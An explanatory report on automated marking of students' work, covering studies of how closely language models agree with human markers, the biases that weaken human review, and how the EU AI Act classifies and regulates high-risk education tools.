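# Human review of automated decisions in education and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

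## How machines mark students' work and where people check it

Automated marking is the use of software to mark students' work. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted a human reader's score from word counts, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems of the same kind help score the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, an English-language test. Since late 2022, general-purpose language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have let any teacher try automated marking without any engineering. Copeland (2026) notes in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that vendors of learning platforms now advertise built-in grading tools. *Edumark AI* (2025), a post from Jisc, the UK's technology agency for colleges and universities, mentions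 pilots of three marking and feedback products.

Some of this marking is formative assessment, which only guides learning, so a bad machine comment on a practice essay does the student little harm. Summative assessment counts towards a final result, so a machine mark (any mark that software produces, even if a person later confirms it) can feed into a high-stakes decision, meaning one that affects a student's qualification, admission, placement or disciplinary record. The usual safeguard is that a person checks the result. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, relies on that check for the education tools it classes as high-risk. Data protection law and exam regulators also rely on it, in their own ways.

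### One essay, from exam hall to certificate

When a student handwrites a history essay in an A-level, England's main school-leaving exam, the exam board scans the script and sends it to a marker who has practised applying the mark scheme. Williamson describes the usual process in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that the exam regulator Ofqual published in January 2026. The mark scheme for an essay typically describes levels of performance, and the marker chooses the level that fits best, then an exact mark within it. The board adds up the marks, converts the total to a grade and issues the certificate. Usually only one person reads the essay, because exam boards do not think it feasible to double-mark everything. Another marker looks at it only if a quality check happens to select the script or someone queries the result.

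So the human system that software would join is itself mostly unchecked, script by script. It relies on training and statistical monitoring.

Software can be used at several stages, starting before marking, when handwriting has to be turned into text. Williamson warns that recognition tools based on language models sometimes "correct" what they read, which is a problem when the student's mistake is what needs marking. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) had models grade photographs of university maths. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the instructors on 89% to 99% of rubric items, depending on the question, and 87% of its errors came from misreading the page. It occasionally transcribed a correct answer that the student had not written.

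Software can propose a mark, and a person can then review every proposal or only a sample. Software can also check a human mark. Both mark the essay independently, and if their marks differ widely, the essay goes to another marker. A third use is routing, where software marks the easy scripts and passes the hard ones to people. Routing needs a reliable way to tell which scripts are hard, and it may save less work than expected. Levine and colleagues cite a trial on a calculus exam in which routing by confidence improved agreement with the human graders, but people had to review 70% of the items.

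Finally, software can adjust grades after marking, for instance by scaling up a harsh marker's marks or fitting a school's results to a statistical expectation. People who check grades at this stage look at the distribution of grades and may never read the essays.

Similar tools are used outside marking. Admissions software scores or ranks applicants, placement software assigns students to a course or level, and monitoring software records an exam by webcam and flags behaviour that might be cheating. These results are harder for a person to check than an essay mark. A marker can reread the essay and judge its quality, but an admissions officer is checking a prediction about someone's future and has nothing comparable to reread. A person reviewing exam recordings sees only what the software flagged.

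### Kinds of marking software

The simplest engine applies a rule, such as giving one point for "oxygen" or a listed misspelling of it and none for anything else. Essays need more than a rule like this, and the systems that mark them fall into three broad kinds.

Feature-based engines measure properties of the text chosen by their designers, such as vocabulary range or length, and combine them using a formula fitted to essays that people have already marked. Neural networks trained on human-marked work find their own patterns in the text, and most of those patterns mean nothing to a human reader. Some developers train such a network from scratch, while others fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on marked scripts. With the third kind, the prompted language model, someone gives a general model the essay, usually with a mark scheme and perhaps a few marked examples,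 and asks for a mark. This approach needs no training on marked scripts, which is the main reason it appeals to exam boards that write new questions every year.

Williamson compares these systems property by property. In condensed form:

| | Feature-based engine | Network trained on marked work | Language model fine-tuned on marked work | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how a mark arises | Yes | No | No | No |
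| Marks rest on relevant features | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Same script always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Possible bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The interpretability row matters most for anyone who has to check a mark. An expert can in principle find out why a feature-based engine gave an essay 14, but nobody can do so directly with the other types. Williamson cites research showing that the reasons a language model generates for a mark may not match the process that produced it, so prompting the model for an explanation is no substitute.

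The "not necessarily" in the repeatability row needs an update. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a Cambridge-led project, describes re-marking 100 essays over five days with three current models. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. These marks are more consistent than the row suggests, but only while the model stays the same. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4's correlation with human scores fell between two dates, possibly because the vendor had updated the model.

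The "No" for prompted models under bias from human marking also looks a little generous. The reason for it is that nobody trains these models on marked scripts for the task. But the same comparison lists their training data as impossible to specify fully, so it is hard to be sure what marked work the data includes.

### How closely current models agree with human markers

Most studies report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Researchers calculate it by dividing the disagreement between two sets of marks by the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each score, and subtracting the result from one. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A QWK of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect. A common threshold for operational use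 is 0.70.

Older results should be reported with their dates. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, most of them on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and found agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. The verdicts that Williamson quotes are from the same period. Two findings from 2024 do not describe the models on sale now: Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4 was level with expert raters on short answers, and Johnson and Zhang found that GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score.

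In the most recent test, from November 2026, Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 18 open-weight models, which a school could run on its own machines, 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. The best model reached a QWK of 0.604, against 0.745 between human raters on the same dataset. Proprietary models did better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 matched the human level with 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a 95% interval from 0.588 to 0.853. The best current models may well agree with human raters on short school essays as closely as the raters agree with each other, but 50 essays are too few to establish this.

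Machines have so far agreed less with human markers on undergraduate work. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the research paper behind the OpRaise report, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used 761 real psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them in March 2026. The highest agreement with the human marks, measured by QWK, was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. The average of the three models' marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark 63%, 53% and 35% of the time, respectively.

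Human markers don't always agree with each other either. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers in UK psychology. The machines' rank agreement is within that range at Cambridge and around or below its lower end at the other two universities.

The pattern of errors matters more to a reviewer than the averages. In both studies, the models gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than people did. In the American test, the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. In the British one, when staff placed two assignments ten marks apart, the models placed them only about three marks apart. The models marked first-class work (70 and above) almost 12 marks lower than staff did on average, and work below 50 higher by about as much. Corsi and colleagues described the problem in some of their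 prompts and asked the models to correct for it, but this didn't improve any model's accuracy.

A second model is also a poor check on the first. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models' confidence ratings were uninformative, which makes them a poor basis for choosing which assignments a person should check.

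### Why agreement does not prove that a mark is valid

A mark is valid to the extent that it reflects what the assessment is meant to measure, such as historical argument or command of a subject. Agreement between machine and human markers is evidence of validity, but weaker evidence than it seems.

Rangel and Davalos built an automated system that marks essays only by their word count, using 100 human-scored essays to convert length into a score. It reached a QWK of 0.688 on the remaining essays, higher than any of the 18 open-weight models. It agrees with human markers because longer essays in this collection tend to get higher scores. It would still be unsuitable for awarding qualifications, and a pupil who learned how it worked could get a higher score by padding their essay.

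Williamson notes that agreement with human markers, on its own, can support only the claim that software predicts the mark a person would have given. It does not show that the software responds to the same qualities in the work. Without further evidence, an exam board could not rule out that a system had based its mark on only the first half of an answer.

The 2026 studies suggest that machines and people weigh different things, though not in one consistent direction. On the American essays, the models paid less attention to length than the human raters did. Rangel and Davalos allow that this may bring the models closer to the rubric, so some disagreements may be due to human error. On the British assignments, the machine marks followed surface features of the writing more closely than the human marks did. Measurable language features, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the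 variation in the models' averaged marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging inflates the gap somewhat, but the figure for each model on its own was still at least 32%. Sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but had no detectable link to the human marks. Corsi and colleagues worry about which students benefit, since such features vary with language background and schooling.

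### Two ways a check can go wrong

If agreement can't guarantee validity, validity depends heavily on the human reviewer, who can read for the argument when the machine can't. Two well-known tendencies interfere with this review, and people often confuse them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Suppose software proposes 14 out of 20 for a geography answer and raises no warning. The marker notices that half the answer addresses a different question, assumes the software has already accounted for that, and confirms the 14.

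Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it, whoever supplied the number. Suppose a marker opens a psychology essay and sees a machine's proposed mark of 60. Without seeing that mark, she would have given the essay 72. She reads every page, decides that 60 is too low, and settles on 66. The student loses a First, but the records will make her look like a diligent reviewer who overruled the machine.

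The first marker showed automation bias by trusting the software too much. The second didn't trust it at all but was still anchored by its mark, and a 60 pencilled in by a colleague could have pulled her just as far. Hiding the number until she had committed to her own mark would have protected her. It would not address automation bias in a system that sends people only the scripts it has flagged, because the harm there comes from scripts the reviewers never see. Anchoring also preserves the software's squeeze towards the middle. If reviewers drift towards the proposed mark, the best students lose marks and the weakest gain them, even when a person reads every script.

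Williamson makes the more general point that people may be worse at checking a task than at doing it, particularly when most of what they check is right. OpRaise warns that work pressure could push markers to accept the software's marks. Yet the staff, students and advisers whom OpRaise consulted agreed that software should never determine the final mark, and some students would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The machine errors in these studies are largely systematic, and Williamson cites an argument from the assessment researcher Paul Newton that the public forgives such errors less readily than random ones.

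It is easy to have someone sign off a machine's mark, but lawmakers and the public expect a reviewer to form a view of the student's work and change the mark when it is wrong. Can reviewers do that with the time and information that schools, universities and exam boards give them?

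## Which education tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a tool's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but carry the Act's strictest duties. A vendor can't avoid those duties by having a teacher confirm every result because, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a human check doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop a system, is itself a requirement for high-risk systems, so promising it doesn't exempt a tool.

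The Commission, the EU's executive, published this draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. For now the draft is the best indication of how national authorities will read the Act, though some of its examples seem to conflict with its own rules.

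### The four uses in Annex III

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and point 3 deals with education. The list is exhaustive, so a tool that fits none of these four uses is not high-risk as an education tool, however much it matters to students:

- **Point 3(a), admission and assignment.** This covers software that determines who gets into an institution or assigns people to one. The Commission includes assignment to a course within an institution, and also scholarship software, because money can decide whether someone enrols.
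- **Point 3(b), evaluation of learning outcomes.** Marking belongs here.
- **Point 3(c), the appropriate level of education.** Placement tests are the obvious case. Another is software that recommends a programme for a child with special educational needs, using test results, teachers' comments and medical history.
- **Point 3(d), monitoring for prohibited behaviour during tests.** This is the webcam and keystroke software that flags possible cheating.

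The Commission reads "educational institution" broadly, to include everything from nursery schools to adult education, public or private, online or in person. An exam board that does no teaching seems to be covered too, because the Commission's draft includes systems for use "in the context of" such institutions as well as within them. The Act doesn't bind English exam boards that mark exams sat in England, although vendors may sell them the same tools they sell in the EU.

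The Commission draws the line for point 3(b) between summative and formative assessment. Software that determines a final grade, or an intermediate grade that feeds into one, is high-risk, but a tutor program that adjusts the difficulty of exercises or comments on practice work is not. This reading is generous to vendors, because the Act's wording for point 3(b) expressly includes learning outcomes used to steer a student's learning, and an adaptive tutor that picks a pupil's next module seems to do that. The Commission itself mentions steering as one use of an evaluation in its draft, a few paragraphs before it excludes adaptive tutors, so a court could take a wider view.

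### Intended purpose

Under the Act, a system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", the use its provider intends. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. For most education tools, the provider is the vendor. Authorities determine the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A use outside that purpose may be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines separately.

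A provider must classify a system before putting it on the market. If two vendors sold nearly identical essay software, one for practice and the other for final marks, only the software for final marks would be high-risk.

A tool can easily move between these categories. In the Commission's example, a learning assistant gives students feedback and produces a report at the end of each unit with their grades, strengths and weaknesses. Most of this is formative, but the teacher also uses the reports to help decide end-of-year grades, so the Commission classes the assistant as high-risk. The classification is straightforward because the assistant is intended partly for that use. If the vendor had intended the reports only for revision and a teacher used them for grading anyway, that would be a change of purpose by the user, which Article 25 covers.

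### Four exceptions, and why profiling removes them

Under Article 6(3), a system with one of the four uses can still fall outside the high-risk category if its provider shows that at least one of four exceptions applies. The exceptions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights.

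The exception for a **narrow procedural task** covers jobs like sorting school applications by the year group applied for. It doesn't cover ranking the applicants or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful", because both involve judgement.

Software may also **improve the result of a completed human activity**. A teacher who has written an exam paper can use software to check it for ambiguous questions or inconsistencies with the mark scheme, provided the software does not change the paper's substance or difficulty.

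A third exception covers software that **detects decision-making patterns**, or departures from them, in decisions people have already made. The software must not replace or influence those decisions without "proper human review".

Finally, software may do a **preparatory task**, such as translating application documents or suggesting questions a teacher could use to find out whether a student is ready for a course. The draft allows general background information, but a recommendation about a particular student is not preparatory, because it evaluates the case itself and so plays too large a part in the decision.

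The Commission treats modules as one system if together they influence decisions about individuals, so providers can't avoid these limits by splitting a product into parts that each look harmless. A calculator that averages grades may be exempt on its own, but not when it is the last step of a package that also proposes the grades.

A system that performs profiling cannot use any of the four exceptions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The exceptions are for software that does not affect the substance of a decision, and the Act presumably excludes profiling systems because evaluating someone's abilities or behaviour contributes to that substance.

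The rule that systems that perform profiling are always high-risk could make many of the exceptions in Article 6(3) unavailable in education. The Commission counts software that assigns pupils to schools using their home address, siblings' schools and parental status as profiling. Its general definition of profiling includes analysing a person's ability to perform a task, which fairly describes marking an essay. In its draft, the Commission also states that education tools will "often" perform profiling and should then always be high-risk. On that reading, the exceptions mainly apply to software that handles files, does arithmetic or checks documents written by staff.

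The provider makes this assessment itself. It has to document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database, which schools can consult before they buy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration entry but kept the requirement to register. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

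### How the draft sorts common tools

The Commission sorts its examples into high-risk systems, exempted systems and systems outside the four uses. An exempted system still needs the written assessment and database entry described above, while a system outside the four uses needs neither as an education tool. The table below summarises the examples most relevant to marking, placement and exams.

| Tool | Status under the draft | Reason |
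|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes grades for work counting towards a final result | High-risk, point 3(b) | It affects summative assessment, even if a teacher decides |
| Learning assistant whose reports inform end-of-year grades | High-risk, point 3(b) | Teachers use its output for summative assessment |
| Tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk, point 3(c) | Teachers can override it, but a wrong placement can do lasting harm |
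| Software that watches for cheating during an exam | High-risk, point 3(d) | It monitors and detects prohibited behaviour in a test |
| Weighted-average grade calculator | Exempted | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Reviewer of instructors' past grading patterns | Exempted | It flags anomalies for a person to investigate |
| Checker for errors in a teacher's exam paper | Exempted | It improves completed human work |
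| Plagiarism checker for homework and essays | Outside point 3(d) | It does not monitor a test |
| Pronunciation tool for practice only | Outside point 3(b) | Its feedback doesn't count towards a grade |
| Website that suggests degree courses to school pupils | Outside point 3(a) | It informs the pupil's own choice |

The grade calculator is an odd example because ordinary arithmetic may not count as AI. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and a spreadsheet that applies fixed weights to three test scores doesn't obviously do that. The simplest marking engines, which only match listed words, may also be outside the Act, even though they can decide a student's mark without human review.

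The Commission's draft counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour but limits point 3(d) to controlled situations such as written and oral exams, so software that checks an essay for plagiarism after submission falls outside it. The same reasoning would seem to exclude tools that estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay, although the draft doesn't discuss them. On this reading, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to exam-monitoring software but not to essay checkers, even though a false accusation over either an exam or coursework can end up on a student's disciplinary record.

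### Software that prompts changes to finished marks

Suppose a teacher marks thirty coursework essays, and software then reads them and flags five marks that look wrong. Because the teacher had already finished marking, the vendor might claim that the software either improves completed work or detects patterns in it.

The first claim is weak if the vendor expects marks to change. The European Commission points out that legislators deliberately chose "improve" over "review". In its view, an improvement should not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected, and a new coursework mark can do so. The same limit applies to another example the vendor could cite from the draft, software that flags errors in finished human work.

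The exception for detecting patterns is less restrictive, because it allows a person to change a mark after seeing what the software found. Under the Commission's conditions, the original assessment must be complete, so a provisional mark awaiting the software's check might not qualify. The software may compare decisions with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new assessment. It should also explain any discrepancy it finds, so that the reviewer can consider it alongside everything the first marker considered.

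Under these conditions, software could report that a teacher gave one group lower marks than she had previously given for similar work, but not that an essay deserves 14 when she gave it 11. This makes it hard for vendors to present a machine second opinion as only a quality check. In parallel marking, for example, a person and a machine mark the same work independently, and the work goes to a further marker if their marks differ widely. The machine therefore has to evaluate every essay. If the essays count towards a final grade, the system is very likely high-risk, even if no student ever receives the machine mark.

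Software that looks only for patterns may still profile the teacher. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses software to find departures from its usual hiring decisions, and the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission considers this profiling, so the exception does not apply. Yet the draft exempts software that tracks individual instructors' grading over time. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, also give inconsistencies in a teacher's grading pattern as an example of what the exception is for, so legislators clearly meant to allow some tracking of this kind. The line most likely falls between comparing decisions and judging the person who made them. A head teacher who used the software's flags for staff appraisals would probably cross it.

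The exception is also somewhat circular. It exempts a system from the Act's human oversight rules on the basis that someone will review its output properly, but the exemption also removes the requirement to make sure that the reviewer is competent.

### Software that confirms an invigilator's suspicion

The draft's least convincing example is about an online test. A human invigilator suspects cheating because a student repeatedly looks away from the screen or types as if copying, and runs an AI system to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The system, trained on examples of cheating, reports unusual keystrokes or mouse movements and classes the behaviour as consistent with cheating. The invigilator reads the report and decides whether to take it further. The European Commission exempts the system on the grounds that it improves a completed human activity.

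The Commission's test requires a finished activity with a result, but a suspicion is only the start of an inquiry, so it is hard to see what activity has been completed. The system also does much more than refine someone's finished work, because it gives an opinion on a particular student, can reverse the invigilator's view, and may trigger a formal investigation.

Profiling is an even bigger obstacle, because no exception can apply to a system that does it. This system analyses a student's behaviour to judge whether the student is cheating, which closely fits the draft's definition of profiling.

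The example is partly defensible. Software that scans every candidate will wrongly flag some students whom no person would have suspected, and waiting until a person is suspicious avoids this. But it does not protect a student whom the invigilator has wrongly suspected, and someone who already suspects cheating may be slow to question a report that supports the suspicion. The draft classes real-time software that looks for signs of cheating as high-risk, and the analysis in the exempted example is much the same, except that a person suspected cheating first. A university would be unwise to rely on this exemption unless it is kept in the final guidelines, and even then a court could reject it.

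Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's online overview of the law, the ban has applied since February 2025. A proctoring product therefore can't report that a candidate's face or typing rhythm suggests nervousness, even as a hint for a human reviewer.

### When a teacher pastes essays into a chatbot

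The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask whether general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people can use them for anything. Under the European Commission's draft, the answer depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the tool's intended purpose includes those uses and the tool is high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising encourages them.

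Suppose a history teacher pastes her class's coursework into a general chatbot and asks for marks out of 20, which will count towards the final grade. If the chatbot company has not ruled out this kind of use, then on the Commission's reading the chatbot was already high-risk when the company put it on the market, and the company has a provider's duties. The school has fewer duties as a deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their authority.

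If the company has clearly and consistently ruled out grading, the chatbot it sells is not high-risk in this respect. Article 25 then becomes important. It transfers the provider's duties to another party that does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, as a university might with a marking engine it has bought (a contract can allocate the duties differently);
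- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

It is unclear whether an individual teacher changes a chatbot's intended purpose by using it in a way its provider excluded. The Act defines intended purpose through the provider's own documents, which the teacher hasn't changed, and it has a separate concept of misuse for uses outside that purpose. The Commission's draft doesn't resolve this, and the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published the draft.

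The case for treating the school as the provider grows stronger as the school gets more involved. A school that writes a standard prompt around its mark scheme, gives staff accounts and tells them to mark coursework with the chatbot has effectively set up a marking system, and would be prudent to assume that it is now the provider.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must give the new provider, here the school, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that has properly excluded grading can probably rely on this exception, which would leave the school responsible for a system it has no right to inspect.

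The cooperation duty is more likely to help with specialised products. Suppose a vendor sells software that gives feedback on practice essays, and its documentation describes that use without forbidding others. If a college starts using the software for final marks, the college may become the provider, but the vendor has to help it.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including all the education tools above, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

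Late technical standards were one of the main reasons. Providers that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

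The Act's rules for high-risk education tools apply from 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, they cover a system that was on the market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly from then on. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the published regulation prevails.

Whether the high-risk requirements apply to a tool depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. A vendor that lawfully sells an essay marker to a single college in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other private colleges in 2029 without meeting those requirements. Neither the amended article nor its recital defines a significant design change. Replacing the language model inside a marking tool might well qualify, which would give vendors a legal reason to keep selling an older and less accurate marker.

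Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. State schools and public universities may well count as public authorities for this purpose, but the amended article doesn't say so. A private school using the same software has no final deadline as long as the design stays unchanged.

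## What the Act requires of vendors, schools and universities

The EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk marking tool to design it so that a person can oversee it, and requires the school or university using the tool to assign that person. The Act is fairly specific about what this person should understand and be able to do, but it sets no minimum time per script and no minimum share of the tool's errors that the person must catch.

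Most of these duties apply from 2 December 2027. The current wording is the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus.

### Article 14 on a marker's screen

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* allows the provider to build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A vendor might build a screen that shows the student's script next to the proposed mark, and also tell the university to have a senior examiner re-mark a sample. The measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Software that releases marks unless someone objects therefore needs stronger measures than software that requires a marker to enter each mark.

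Either way, the vendor chooses the measures. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, Colonna (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, sees this as a weakness because engineers at the companies whose products create the risks end up deciding what a vague legal principle means in practice.

Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't mention marking, but each ability has a fairly natural equivalent on a marker's screen:

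| Clause | The overseer must be able to | On a marker's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | A note on the tool's known errors, and a view of the whole batch that would reveal a drift in marks |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A warning about accepting proposed marks too readily, backed by training |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A statement of what a proposed "14" means and how uncertain it is |
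| 14(4)(d) | Decline to use the system, or override or reverse its output | A mark box that the marker can edit, and a way to mark a script from scratch |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A button that pauses the batch, holds back provisional marks and returns the remaining scripts to people |

The note on known errors could make a real difference, because a marker who knows that current models tend to undermark first-class work will look more closely at a promising essay with a proposed mark of 62. Interpreting the output is harder, since a marker may mistake the reasons a language model generates for the actual basis of its mark.

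A marker can also have the power to override a mark but find it burdensome to use. If she can accept a mark with one click but needs a written justification and a moderator's approval to change it, she has a strong reason to accept, especially with eighty scripts left. Article 14 doesn't expressly rule out this design, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively".

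An "accept all" button would be harder to defend. Oversight has to address the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and it is easy to foresee a tired marker confirming a whole batch without reading it.

The Act allows a single person to confirm a proposed exam mark. Article 14(5) requires at least two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for biometric systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage.

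### Awareness of automation bias

It is unusual for a statute to mention automation bias, a concept from psychology. Colonna calls the concept "extra-juridical", citing *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper by the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier. They argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The Act currently requires only awareness of the bias, and they question whether it should regulate the bias itself.

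The university controls most of the context for marking. It decides how many scripts each marker gets, how soon the marks are due and whether it pays by the hour or by the script. The vendor must enable markers to stay aware of automation bias but controls none of these conditions. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

A vendor could also easily claim to have met the awareness clause by putting a banner above every proposed mark, whether or not the banner changed how markers behaved.

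Article 14's clause on over-reliance may not cover anchoring at all, because it describes a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. A marker who distrusts the tool but whose marks still shift towards the ones it proposes isn't relying on it in the ordinary sense, though a court could stretch "over-relying" to cover her. Hiding the proposed mark until she has entered her own would be a sensible measure under Article 14, but the Act doesn't require it.

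### What the vendor must disclose, and who checks it

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires vendors to provide instructions for use so that universities know enough about a system to oversee it. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, circumstances that could affect accuracy, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Vendors must also disclose any changes, which could include replacing the underlying model, that they had already planned when the system underwent its conformity assessment.

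A university can't tell from an accuracy figure alone which scripts need attention, since a tool can pull marks towards the middle and still have a respectable QWK. The duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy is more useful, because it should oblige a vendor to disclose that its tool undermarks the best work. Vendors have to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". That gives them some discretion, though it would be hard to argue that results for second-language writers are irrelevant to an essay-marking tool.

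For most education tools, the vendor checks its own compliance. Before selling the tool, it must complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool in the EU database. A recital in the EU's Digital Omnibus confirms that outside assessment bodies currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems. Colonna objects that self-assessment lets vendors decide what level of harm is acceptable. Authorities can demand proof of conformity at any time, but they might not do so until after students have their results.

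### What the school or university must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. A school or university must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the "necessary support". For marking, competence presumably means knowing the subject as well as the software. Authority may be the harder condition to meet, because a doctoral student on an hourly contract may know the subject well but still hesitate to overrule a system the department has just bought.

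The deployer must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. An exam office that scans handwritten scripts would be wise to read this as a duty to supply legible scans and the right mark scheme.

The deployer must monitor the system during use. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, part of an online collection of education technology law, reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A tool that systematically undermarked disabled students could therefore qualify, though a single badly marked essay probably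 wouldn't.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Universities should check their retention period against their appeal deadlines. If a student can challenge a result after eight months, deleting the logs after six would remove the best evidence of what the tool proposed.

The institution must tell students that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act also requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which workers will be "subject". Marking software evaluates students, so the staff who mark with it may fall outside this rule. They would have a stronger claim to be covered if the software also reported to managers how often each marker changed a proposed mark.

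Article 4 concerns AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It already applies to all AI systems. Until 2026 it required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. The European Union now requires them only to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and has added that they do not have to guarantee any individual's level. It said it made the change because of the burden on organisations, particularly small ones. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, counts the literacy requirement among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened.

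The change matters less for high-risk marking tools than for ordinary chatbots, because Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training. A university that offers an optional webinar may satisfy Article 4, but it still breaches Article 26 if its markers don't understand the tool.

### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies to bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. Colonna counts education as a public service, so private universities may also be covered.

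The assessment describes how the institution will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It also covers how people will oversee the system and what the institution will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The institution then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. It must update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or one from the vendor. A vendor's assessment would be a poor substitute for the section on oversight, since the vendor doesn't know how many scripts each marker will get.

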